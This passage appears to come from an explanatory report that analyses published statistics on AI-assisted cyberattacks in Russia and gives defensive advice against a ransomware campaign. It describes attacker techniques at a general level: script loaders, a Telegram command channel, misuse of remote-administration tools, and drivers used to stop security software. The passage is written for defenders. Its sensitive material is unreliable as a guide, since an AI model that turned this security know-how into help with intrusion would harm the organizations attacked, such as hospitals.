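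The term "critical information infrastructure" comes from a 2017 Russian law that applies to public bodies and companies that own or run computer systems in certain fields. Clifford Chance's *New Legislation Regulating Cyber Security and the Internet* (2017) lists these fields: healthcare, science, transport, communications, energy, finance, oil and gas, nuclear power, defence, space, mining, metals and chemicals.

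IEA's *Law on security of critical information infrastructure* (2025) describes what the law requires of infrastructure owners in the energy sector. They must sort their systems by importance, protect the significant ones and take part in a state scheme for detecting and responding to cyber incidents. That scheme would be a natural source for a count of attacks on critical infrastructure, but Izvestia attributes its count to security companies.

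The list does not include retail or housing services, so it covers only some of Forbidden Hyena's targets. It covers hospitals and power companies but not retail chains, and it covers a government agency only if the agency's systems serve one of the listed fields.

Izvestia may have meant the phrase more loosely. Lidings' *Critical Infrastructure Facilities Face the Risk of Temporary Administration* describes a separate decree with a broader, open-ended definition that could extend to food and pharmaceutical companies. Smakova, Rozhkov and Soloviova (2026) note in *Overview Of Key Security Developments in Critical Information Infrastructure (CII)* that the CII rules stopped covering individual entrepreneurs on 1 September 2025, partway through the period in question. This change probably makes little difference to the totals, but a careful comparison of 2024 with 2025 would use one definition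 for both years.

The three populations overlap only partly. A targeted attack on a Russian bank belongs in all of them. If a Russian retailer catches malware from a mass mailing, that counts only as an attack on a Russian company. A targeted attack on a ministry in Kazakhstan might count among BI.ZONE's targeted attacks, because the company's annual study also covers other members of the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a group of former Soviet countries. It would not count as an attack on a Russian company or on Russian infrastructure. Growth in one population is therefore weak evidence of growth in another.

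### How 93% growth fits with a share under 1%

The two figures are compatible because one measures growth and the other size. In this hypothetical example, there are 10,000 attacks each year, and the AI-assisted share in 2025 is the highest that BI.ZONE's figure allows.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All attacks | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| AI-assisted attacks | about 52 | 100 |
| Share of all attacks | 0.52% | 1% |

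For every 10,000 attacks, the number showing signs of AI rises from about 52 in 2024 (100 divided by 1.93) to 100, or 1%. The number nearly doubles, but the increase is only about half a percentage point.

If the total had also grown, the share might not have risen. With 5,000 attacks in 2024 and 10,000 in 2025, the same 52 and 100 cases would mean a slight fall, from 1.04% to 1%. The claim about critical infrastructure needs a separate count, because attacks on it could have stayed level, for example at 20 of the 52 in 2024 and 20 of the 100 in 2025.

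Kommersant's *Каждый шестой взлом ИТ-инфраструктуры в мире совершается с помощью ИИ* reports that worldwide traffic from autonomous AI agents scanning networks for weaknesses grew almost 80-fold in a year. The growth was from a low base, and Oleg Yablokov, an expert the newspaper quotes, points out that autonomous agents made up only 1.7% of AI traffic at the end of 2025. He also warns against applying worldwide figures directly to Russia.

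BI.ZONE's percentages imply a lower limit on its counts. The smallest whole numbers that give a 93% rise after rounding are 14 and 27. So if the percentage compares two counts of attacks, BI.ZONE found AI use in at least 27 attacks in 2025. If the 1% figure covers the same population, there were at least 2,700 attacks in all. If the counts were close to 14 and 27, one campaign against a dozen organizations could account for almost the whole increase.

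### What BI.ZONE has published about its count

The 1% figure also appears in the announcement of *Threat Zone 2026*, BI.ZONE's annual survey for 2025. The survey draws on the company's tracking of more than 100 groups and clusters that attacked organizations in Russia and other CIS countries. BI.ZONE's threat intelligence, monitoring and incident response teams contributed to it.

The announcement on CNews comes closest to defining an AI-assisted attack. It says attackers used AI capabilities, "for example" to write malicious scripts, in no more than 1% of attacks. It does not say whether a phishing email or a translated ransom note would also qualify, or how sure an analyst must be that AI was used.

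Neither the announcement nor the survey's web page gives the number of attacks, the number with signs of AI, or a breakdown of those by industry. In the announcement's breakdown of attacks in general, government bodies received 14%, financial organizations 11%, and transport and retail 10% each. Retail is outside the legal definition of critical information infrastructure, so the survey's totals can't be used as a count of attacks on such infrastructure.

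The 1% is probably a share of targeted attacks, although the announcement says only "attacks". BI.ZONE's *Espionage surges to 42% of all attacks in Q1 2026* (2026) compares espionage's share of "recorded targeted attacks" in early 2025 with the survey's figure for the whole year, which makes sense only if the survey also counts targeted attacks. The survey's 16% for hacktivism is also midway between the 20% and 12% that the Forbidden Hyena release gave for the two halves of 2025, so that release probably used the same data. If so, BI.ZONE's 93% and 1% refer to the same kind of attack, but the company hasn't confirmed this.

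### What analysts notice and what they miss

BI.ZONE can count only the AI use that its analysts recognize. Suppose attackers used AI in 1,000 of the 10,000 hypothetical attacks each year, and analysts recognized it in 52 attacks in 2024 and 100 in 2025. The published number would nearly double even though attackers used AI equally often in both years.

Analysts may have become better at detecting AI use by 2025, since they had seen more examples and had more reason to look for them. Newer chatbots may also have left more obvious traces, such as longer comments in code. A security company can reduce this problem by rechecking older files with its newer methods, but BI.ZONE does not say whether it did this for 2024.

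Better detection affects statistics on every kind of attack. CNews' *Solar JSOC* (2026) reports that, according to Dmitry Ivanov of Solar, AI speeds up parts of an attack but cannot explain the whole rise in detected incidents, because defenders now see more. Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Как хакеры используют искусственный интеллект* (2026) reports that Solar's monitoring centre recorded 742,000 suspected incidents in the first half of 2026, 40% more than a year earlier. Confirmed incidents rose by only 17%, to just over 17,000.

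Mistakes also distort a count more when the thing counted is rare. The signs of AI authorship are imperfect. If analysts wrongly saw AI in one attack in 200, they would count 50 false cases in 10,000 attacks, half of the 100 in the example.

Other errors make the count too low. Edited AI code can pass as human work, and AI-written text is even harder to recognize, since a competent phishing email looks much the same whether a person or an AI wrote it.

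BI.ZONE's figure must leave out much of the AI use in phishing. By the company's own count, 64% of targeted attacks in 2025 began with a phishing message. CNews' *«Информзащита»: ИИ используется в 8 из 10 фишинговых атак* (2025) reports that, according to the Russian security company Informzashchita, fraudsters use AI in about 80% of phishing incidents. If the same share applied to the phishing attacks BI.ZONE counted, AI would have played a part in about 51% of all the targeted attacks in its count (0.64 × 0.80).

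Informzashchita's estimate may be far too high. CNews' *Positive Technologies* (2026) estimates that AI wrote only about 4% of messages in 2025, rising to 40–50% over the new year holidays. But even 4% would mean that about 2.6% of the attacks in BI.ZONE's data used AI, more than twice BI.ZONE's maximum.

The comparison is rough because one figure is a share of messages and the other is a share of attacks. Positive Technologies' *ИИ в 2026*, for instance, counts a mass phishing mailing as one attack however many people receive it. Still, BI.ZONE's figure almost certainly excludes most AI-written phishing, because analysts either can't recognize it or don't count it. The figure is best read as the share of attacks in which BI.ZONE noticed AI, and attackers probably used AI in a larger share.

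Other estimates also suggest that attackers' use of AI grew in 2025. CrowdStrike reported an 89% rise worldwide in operations by attackers using AI, according to TechBriefly (2026). In Izvestia's article, Sergei Zybnev of Bastion cites foreign estimates of 70%. These figures only modestly support BI.ZONE's 93%, because the companies watch different attackers and may all have become better at spotting AI over the same year.

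### The figures for 2026

Later figures show steeper growth, but they measure different things.

| Figure | Period | What it counts | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold increase (BI.ZONE) | Early 2026 | AI-assisted targeted attacks | Not stated |
| 250% rise (BI.ZONE) | February to early March 2026 | Attacks using the BlackHawk loader | Apparently the month before |
| 1.1% to 5.6% (Positive Technologies) | July to September 2026 | Intrusion attempts using AI, as a share of network threats | April to June 2026 |

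The threefold increase is the closest follow-up to the 93% figure, because BI.ZONE applies both to targeted attacks in the same sentence. The Russian version, on CNews, says the number has grown threefold "since the start of 2026". That could mean compared with the same months of 2025, the last months of 2025 or January. If AI-assisted attacks in the hypothetical example rose from a rate of 100 a year to 300, and the total stayed at 10,000, AI's share would be 3%.

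BlackHawk is a loader that delivers password-stealing programs and a remote access trojan. A 250% rise means 3.5 times as many attacks. BI.ZONE counted attacks with this one loader, though CNews's headline described a sharp rise in attacks using AI. BI.ZONE attributes to AI the smaller loaders that come before BlackHawk in the chain, but not BlackHawk itself, based on the same signs it used for Forbidden Hyena's scripts.

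A one-month jump in the use of a single tool may reflect only a busy campaign. The jump could also have contributed to the threefold increase, because the periods overlap, but BI.ZONE doesn't say whether that total includes BlackHawk attacks.

The October figure comes from the Russian security company Positive Technologies and concerns much smaller events. Vedomosti's *ИИ стал чаще атаковать сайты российских компаний* (2026) reports that intrusion attempts using AI grew about fivefold in one quarter, to 1.7 million. BI.ZONE and the cloud company Cloud.ru told the newspaper they saw an upward trend too. The 1.7 million attempts were 5.6% of all threats, which puts the total at about 30 million. The previous quarter's figures give about the same total, so the share rose because AI-assisted attempts increased, not because other threats declined.

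The same study counted 31 million alerts about suspicious requests connected with AI, up 65%. Alerts and attempts must be different units, because the AI-related alerts outnumbered the implied total of threats. AI activity therefore grew by 65% when measured in alerts, or about 400% when measured in attempts.

Most of the jump came in August, when activity with signs of AI was 3.8 times July's level, according to Vesti's *Число кибератак с использованием ИИ выросло в пять раз за три месяца* (2026). It fell slightly in September. Attackers mostly used AI to explore websites and probe them for common weaknesses, which an agent can do thousands of times a day. Either a new attack tool or a new detection rule could produce such a jump.

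Vesti also mentions that attackers have begun disguising malicious requests to Russian sites as traffic from ChatGPT, Claude and other AI services. If a security product identifies AI traffic by the name given in the request, it would count an ordinary program using one of those names as AI. Vesti doesn't explain how Positive Technologies recognizes AI, so it's unclear whether this affects the company's numbers.

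These figures count different things, so they don't form a single series. A targeted attack may be an intrusion lasting weeks, while an intrusion attempt may fail within seconds. Multiplying the figures together with the 93% would give a hundredfold rise in AI-assisted attacks since 2024, which nobody has measured.

### Questions to ask of such a statistic

To judge similar figures, readers need to know who did the counting, what they counted, out of what total, and what they treated as evidence of AI use.

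Each security company sees mainly its own customers and the attackers it tracks, so their figures can differ. Spikatel, a Russian company, found AI tools in about 16% of attacks on the financial sector from January to April 2026, according to www1.ru's *AI Goes Dark Side* (2026). That is far above BI.ZONE's 1%, but it covers one industry and a later period. F6 told the same outlet that specialists had mainly seen isolated cases in 2025, so part of the difference may be real growth in AI use.

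The unit counted can change a figure even more than the source does. CNews' *28% промышленных компаний в мире в 2025 г. подвергались кибератакам* (2026) reports Kaspersky's finding that 28% of industrial companies worldwide faced AI-assisted attacks in 2025. One such attack during the year is enough to include a company. If 1% of attacks used AI and a company faced 33 separate attacks, it would have about a 28% chance of facing at least one that used AI. Positive Technologies also reports a doubling, but it counts techniques. Attackers had used AI in 10% of the techniques in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, twice the share in 2024, and a single documented case is enough to include a technique.

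A percentage also needs the attack counts for both periods. Without them, readers can't tell whether attacks rose from 14 to 27 or from 1,400 to 2,700.

The detail most often missing from reports of AI-assisted attacks is the evidence that AI was used, and sometimes there is none. In February 2025, www1.ru reported that reconnaissance had grown from 6.8% to 22% of attacks on Russian companies' websites in the second half of 2024. BI.ZONE's experts attributed the growth to the availability of AI tools. This is possible, but a rise in scanning is not evidence that AI did the scanning, since ordinary programs have scanned websites automatically for decades.

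BI.ZONE could answer all four questions in one sentence. To give an invented example, it could write that its analysts found AI-written code in 58 of 7,000 targeted attacks on organizations in Russia and the CIS in 2025, compared with 30 of 6,500 in 2024, using the same signs to identify it in both years. Those figures would also give a 93% rise and a share under 1%.

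## How to defend against this kind of attack

An organization can defend against this attack without knowing how common AI-assisted attacks are. The steps that BI.ZONE and Kaspersky describe are mostly old, and defenders have several chances to interrupt them before the ransomware runs. But each defensive measure makes some ordinary work harder, which is often why organizations put it off.

### Closing the ways in

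A mail filter that rejects archives containing scripts would stop the group's archives if they arrive by email. Applying the same rule to web downloads would cover another likely route. The rule would block little legitimate mail, because few outsiders have a good reason to send scripts. Filters can't inspect password-protected archives, so someone has to hold those and release the legitimate ones by hand. If a script starts from a folder where a user has just unpacked an archive, the filter has missed something.

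Administrators can also set Windows to open VBScript files in a text editor, so double-clicking one shows the code instead of running it. This protects a victim who opens the loader, but not one who opens the batch file, because the batch file starts the loader directly through the Windows script program.

Exchange servers need prompt updates. Attackers can develop a way to exploit a flaw within days of the fix's release, according to *Microsoft Exchange Server Security Best Practices* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and their Australian and Canadian counterparts. Most of the break-ins Kaspersky reported used much older flaws, which even the last free updates for Exchange 2016 and 2019, released in October 2025, fix.

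Exchange 2016 and 2019 are now a risk in themselves because only the newer Subscription Edition still has support. Microsoft sold extra security updates for the two older versions until the end of October 2026 and ruled out another extension in *Announcing Period 2 Exchange 2016/2019 Extended Security Update (ESU) program* (2026). Microsoft suspended new sales in Russia in 2022, so a Russian organization may have trouble buying the Subscription Edition and may need another company's mail server. If an old server has to stay in use for a while, the NSA guidance recommends putting it in its own part of the network, away from the internet, and passing outside mail through a separate, supported gateway.

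Many organizations fall behind on updates. Nearly 22,000 Exchange servers still lacked the fix for a different critical flaw that Microsoft patched in August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Nearly 22,000 Microsoft Exchange servers remain exposed to critical security flaw (CVE-2026-62911)*. When a server's software is roughly a year out of date, Microsoft's cloud mail service starts to slow or block its messages, which is one sign that the server has been neglected. Updating may leave staff without email while the server restarts.

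An update doesn't remove a web shell that attackers have already installed. Microsoft's built-in antivirus has a rule that blocks the creation of web shells on Exchange servers. An unfamiliar page or program in the web server's folders suggests that the rule failed or was never turned on.

A rule against running programs from removable storage would probably stop BlackReaperRAT from spreading through USB drives, because its shortcuts start a copy of the Windows command interpreter on the drive itself. Blocking all unapproved drives is stricter, but hospitals may receive scans and equipment updates on such drives and would need a separate computer for checking them. A new shortcut for every document on a drive shows that the trojan got past these defenses. The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber intelligence agency, names removable media as a common route into workstations. It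 recommends testing restrictions thoroughly before applying them, so that they don't disrupt an organization's own work.

### Limiting scripts and watching for Telegram

Both the loader and BlackReaperRAT need Windows Script Host, the component that runs VBScript. CISA's *Disable or Monitor Windows Script Host (WSH) Administration Tool CM0078* recommends disabling it where an organization can work without it and monitoring it elsewhere. Disabling it would stop the attack BI.ZONE describes before the trojan arrived. On some systems, however, this can cause problems with updates and system recovery. Old login scripts may also stop working, so administrators should first find out where they still use VBScript. *VBScript deprecation* (Sharma, 2025) describes four ways to check.

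Microsoft (2025) expected to turn VBScript off by default in about 2026 or 2027 and to remove it from Windows later, which will break some Office macros. Attackers can use PowerShell instead, which administrators can rarely do without. Application control, which lets only approved programs and scripts run, can cover both languages, but someone has to keep the approved list current, and staff will sometimes wait for software they need. If Windows Script Host starts on a computer where it should be off, somebody has switched it back on.

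Defenders could also set an alert for Windows Script Host connecting to Telegram. This suggestion is inferred from how BlackReaperRAT receives its commands and is not established guidance. The alert should produce few false alarms, because staff reach Telegram through a browser or its own app and Windows Script Host has almost no ordinary reason to contact it. It requires software that records which program opened each connection, since an ordinary firewall shows only that a computer contacted Telegram.

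Blocking Telegram entirely would also stop the trojan from receiving commands, but it would affect everyone who uses the service for work. The narrower alert would fail if the attackers routed their requests through a browser. In that case, regular connections to Telegram from an unattended computer would be a clue.

### Remote tools, new accounts and stolen passwords

Criminals were misusing AnyDesk well before BI.ZONE reported on Forbidden Hyena. CISA's *Protecting Against Malicious Use of Remote Monitoring and Management Software* describes a widespread campaign that the agency identified in October 2022, in which phishing emails led people to download AnyDesk or a similar program, ScreenConnect.

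An organization should choose one remote-administration tool, list the computers that may use it, and block all other use of such tools. Blocking AnyDesk alone would do little, because Kaspersky also found Panorama9, Tactical RMM and Dev Tunnels in the attackers' toolkit. Searching for program names isn't enough either, because the attackers disguised Panorama9's services as Windows updates. Panorama9's connections to its maker's servers are harder to disguise, and a connection from a computer that isn't on the list means the block has failed. These restrictions mainly inconvenience contractors and equipment suppliers, who may have to change tools or ask for an exception.

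Windows can record every new account, and administrators should check any that doesn't match a request. Alerts should cover ordinary accounts as well as administrator accounts, because the faulty account script would probably create an ordinary one on Russian-language Windows. This will cause some false alarms when the IT department sets up new staff or computers.

One script that Kaspersky describes adds its hidden account to every group on the computer and tries to add it to every group in the organization's network. These changes would stand out in the logs, but the script then wipes them, so the organization needs to copy its logs to a separate server as events happen. If a routine inventory finds an account that triggered no alert, the monitoring has a gap.

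Theft of the password databases is harder to spot because backup software also takes disk snapshots, often every night. A useful alert would trigger on snapshots taken outside the backup schedule, or on a copy of the central database in a temporary folder. The alert will need some weeks of adjustment, during which legitimate backups will set it off. If it misses a theft, the first sign may be one computer logging in as many different employees.

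### Security software and backups

Milkyway tries to stop security software, and Kaspersky found more specialized tools for this in the breached networks. These tools exploit legitimate drivers with security flaws. Drivers run in the core of Windows, so they can stop programs that an ordinary administrator can't. One tool looks for security software about every 700 milliseconds and stops any it finds, so restarting the software doesn't help.

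Administrators should turn on tamper protection, which makes security software harder to switch off, and use Microsoft's block list of flawed drivers. The block list can disable old equipment or programs that depend on those drivers, and tamper protection adds a step when IT staff need to troubleshoot. If a computer is on the network but its security software has stopped reporting, these defenses may have failed, and someone should investigate at once.

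Backups largely determine whether a victim can recover without paying. Milkyway reaches shared folders, so it would probably encrypt a backup on an ordinary network drive, and at least one copy should be offline. The accounts that manage backups should be separate from the organization's Windows accounts, or an intruder with stolen passwords could delete the backups. Organizations should also keep older copies, because the most recent ones may contain the attackers' tools.

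The only way to confirm that a backup works is to restore from it. A timed test should restore a domain controller and at least one important application on equipment isolated from the main network. If a hospital can work on paper for two days but needs five to restore its patient records, its backup plan is inadequate even if the data is intact. Offline backups require storage and staff time, and an organization that restores from one loses whatever was entered after the copy was made.

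### A hospital finds an AnyDesk nobody ordered

Suppose a hospital technician finds AnyDesk on a reception computer, and nobody in the IT department installed it. Equipment suppliers use such programs for support, so one of them may have installed it. The technician should phone the suppliers rather than email them, because an intruder on the mail server could read the messages. If nobody can explain the installation within a few minutes, the hospital should treat it as a break-in but not uninstall anything yet.

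1. Disconnect the computer from the network but leave it on. Turning it off would erase malware that runs only in memory, such as the Sliver implants in Kaspersky's cases. If the computer supports patient care, staff should first move the work elsewhere. If it is already encrypting files and nobody can disconnect it, turning it off is the lesser loss.
2. Disconnect the backup storage and block AnyDesk at the firewall for every computer without an approved use. This should follow within minutes, because attackers who lose a connection may realize that someone has noticed them and start encrypting.
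3. Preserve the evidence, starting with a copy of the computer's memory, which changes fastest. Then copy the disk, including AnyDesk's connection records and the Windows logs. Save the logs from the firewall, mail server and domain controllers before newer entries overwrite them.
4. Find out when AnyDesk arrived, which account installed it and what ran just before. Look on the same computer for new accounts, other remote tools, unfamiliar scheduled tasks and startup entries, and ask which USB drives people have used in it.
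5. Search the rest of the network for the same things. On the mail server, look for web shells. On domain controllers, look for copies of the password database.
6. Close the original way in, remove all the attackers' access in one coordinated operation and rebuild the affected machines from clean copies. Change the passwords from a clean computer as part of that operation, because an intruder who still has access could steal the new ones. If the attackers copied the central database, every employee needs a new password.

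Removing AnyDesk would close only one way in. The attackers could return through a new administrator account, a Sliver implant or a web shell, and BlackReaperRAT could download AnyDesk again. Kaspersky reported finding a web shell at an Egyptian hospital, along with a toolkit much like the one at a Kazakh aviation company. The toolkit at the aviation company included several remote-control frameworks and two legitimate remote-administration tools.

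An AnyDesk installation can be dangerous even if it shows no suspicious activity. CISA and its partners point out that attackers could sell this kind of access, so the person who later encrypts the hospital's files may not be the one who installed the program.

### What AI authorship changes

Behaviour-based detection should work equally well against AI-written and handwritten scripts. Windows logs the creation of a new account in the same way whoever wrote the script, and AnyDesk makes the same network connections. This is an inference from how Windows and AnyDesk work. Neither BI.ZONE nor Kaspersky has published a test comparing the two kinds of script.

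Exact file matching is easier to evade. Security software can compare a file's checksum with those of known malware, but changing a single character in the file changes its checksum. Kaspersky lists three checksums for scripts called "main.ps1", so checking for one would miss the other two versions. AI probably makes such variants easier to produce, though Kaspersky doesn't say that AI produced these. Attackers can also defeat checksums without AI. Four archives on Kaspersky's list contain an identical Sliver implant but have different checksums.

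Checksums can still catch files that attackers reuse unchanged. For example, the attackers took GhostDriver, a tool that stops security software, from GitHub without altering its code. They also can't easily alter the flawed driver inside it, because Windows checks the driver's digital signature.

Faulty scripts may help defenders, because a failed attempt can leave behind an error message, a half-finished change or a discarded file, like the script versions in the cases Kaspersky described. The repeated restarts in the AnyDesk script BI.ZONE described could also add log entries. But nobody has measured whether AI-written scripts leave more traces on average, and attackers who test them on their own computers first would leave fewer.

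Defenders shouldn't raise an alert just because a script looks AI-written, because that would also flag many administrators' own scripts. The detailed comments and clear names in such scripts are more useful after a break-in, when they can help an investigator quickly see what a script was supposed to do, though the investigator still has to check what it actually did.

AI agents would make a bigger difference to defenders than AI-written scripts. The December attack on an internet provider moved too fast for a team that checks its alerts every hour. Against such an attack, security software would have to isolate computers without waiting for a person, and a hospital would have to accept that the software might sometimes cut off an uninfected computer.

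### How Izvestia's advice fits this attack

Izvestia ended its February article with advice from Yuri Tyurin, technical director of MD Audit, and Polina Sokol of Solar. Their advice was about AI-assisted attacks in general, and only some of it applies to this attack.

| Advice | Would it have interrupted this attack? |
|---|---|
| Multifactor authentication | Not at the start, since neither the archives nor ProxyShell requires a stolen password. It could later keep intruders out of remote logins and backup systems. |
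| Training on deepfakes and personalized messages | Deepfake training would not help, as neither company reports faked voices or video. Training people not to open scripts in archives could. |
| Anti-phishing filters | Yes, if the archives came by email and the filter checked inside them. |
| Behavioural analysis | Probably, by noticing a script that contacts Telegram or copies a password database, as long as the attackers hadn't switched it off. |
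| Monitoring accounts for anomalies | Yes, when the attackers created a new account, if someone responded quickly. |
| Publishing less company information | Probably not. Attackers can find vulnerable Exchange servers by scanning the internet. |
| Zero trust | Partly. It could limit how far the intruders spread. |

Zero trust means that a network trusts no user or device by default, even one already inside it. How much this limits an attack depends on the rules an organization sets. For instance, if the reception computer can open only the shared folders that reception needs, those are the only shared folders Milkyway can encrypt when it runs there under the receptionist's account. Such rules take a lot of work to set up, and staff who change jobs or cover for colleagues may be locked out.

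The article's advice omits software updates, limits on scripts and offline backups. Disabling Windows Script Host would have stopped the loader in the archives, and Exchange updates would have blocked the entry route in most of Kaspersky's cases. An organization that can make only a few changes should start with these two and a tested offline backup, and leave deepfake training for later.
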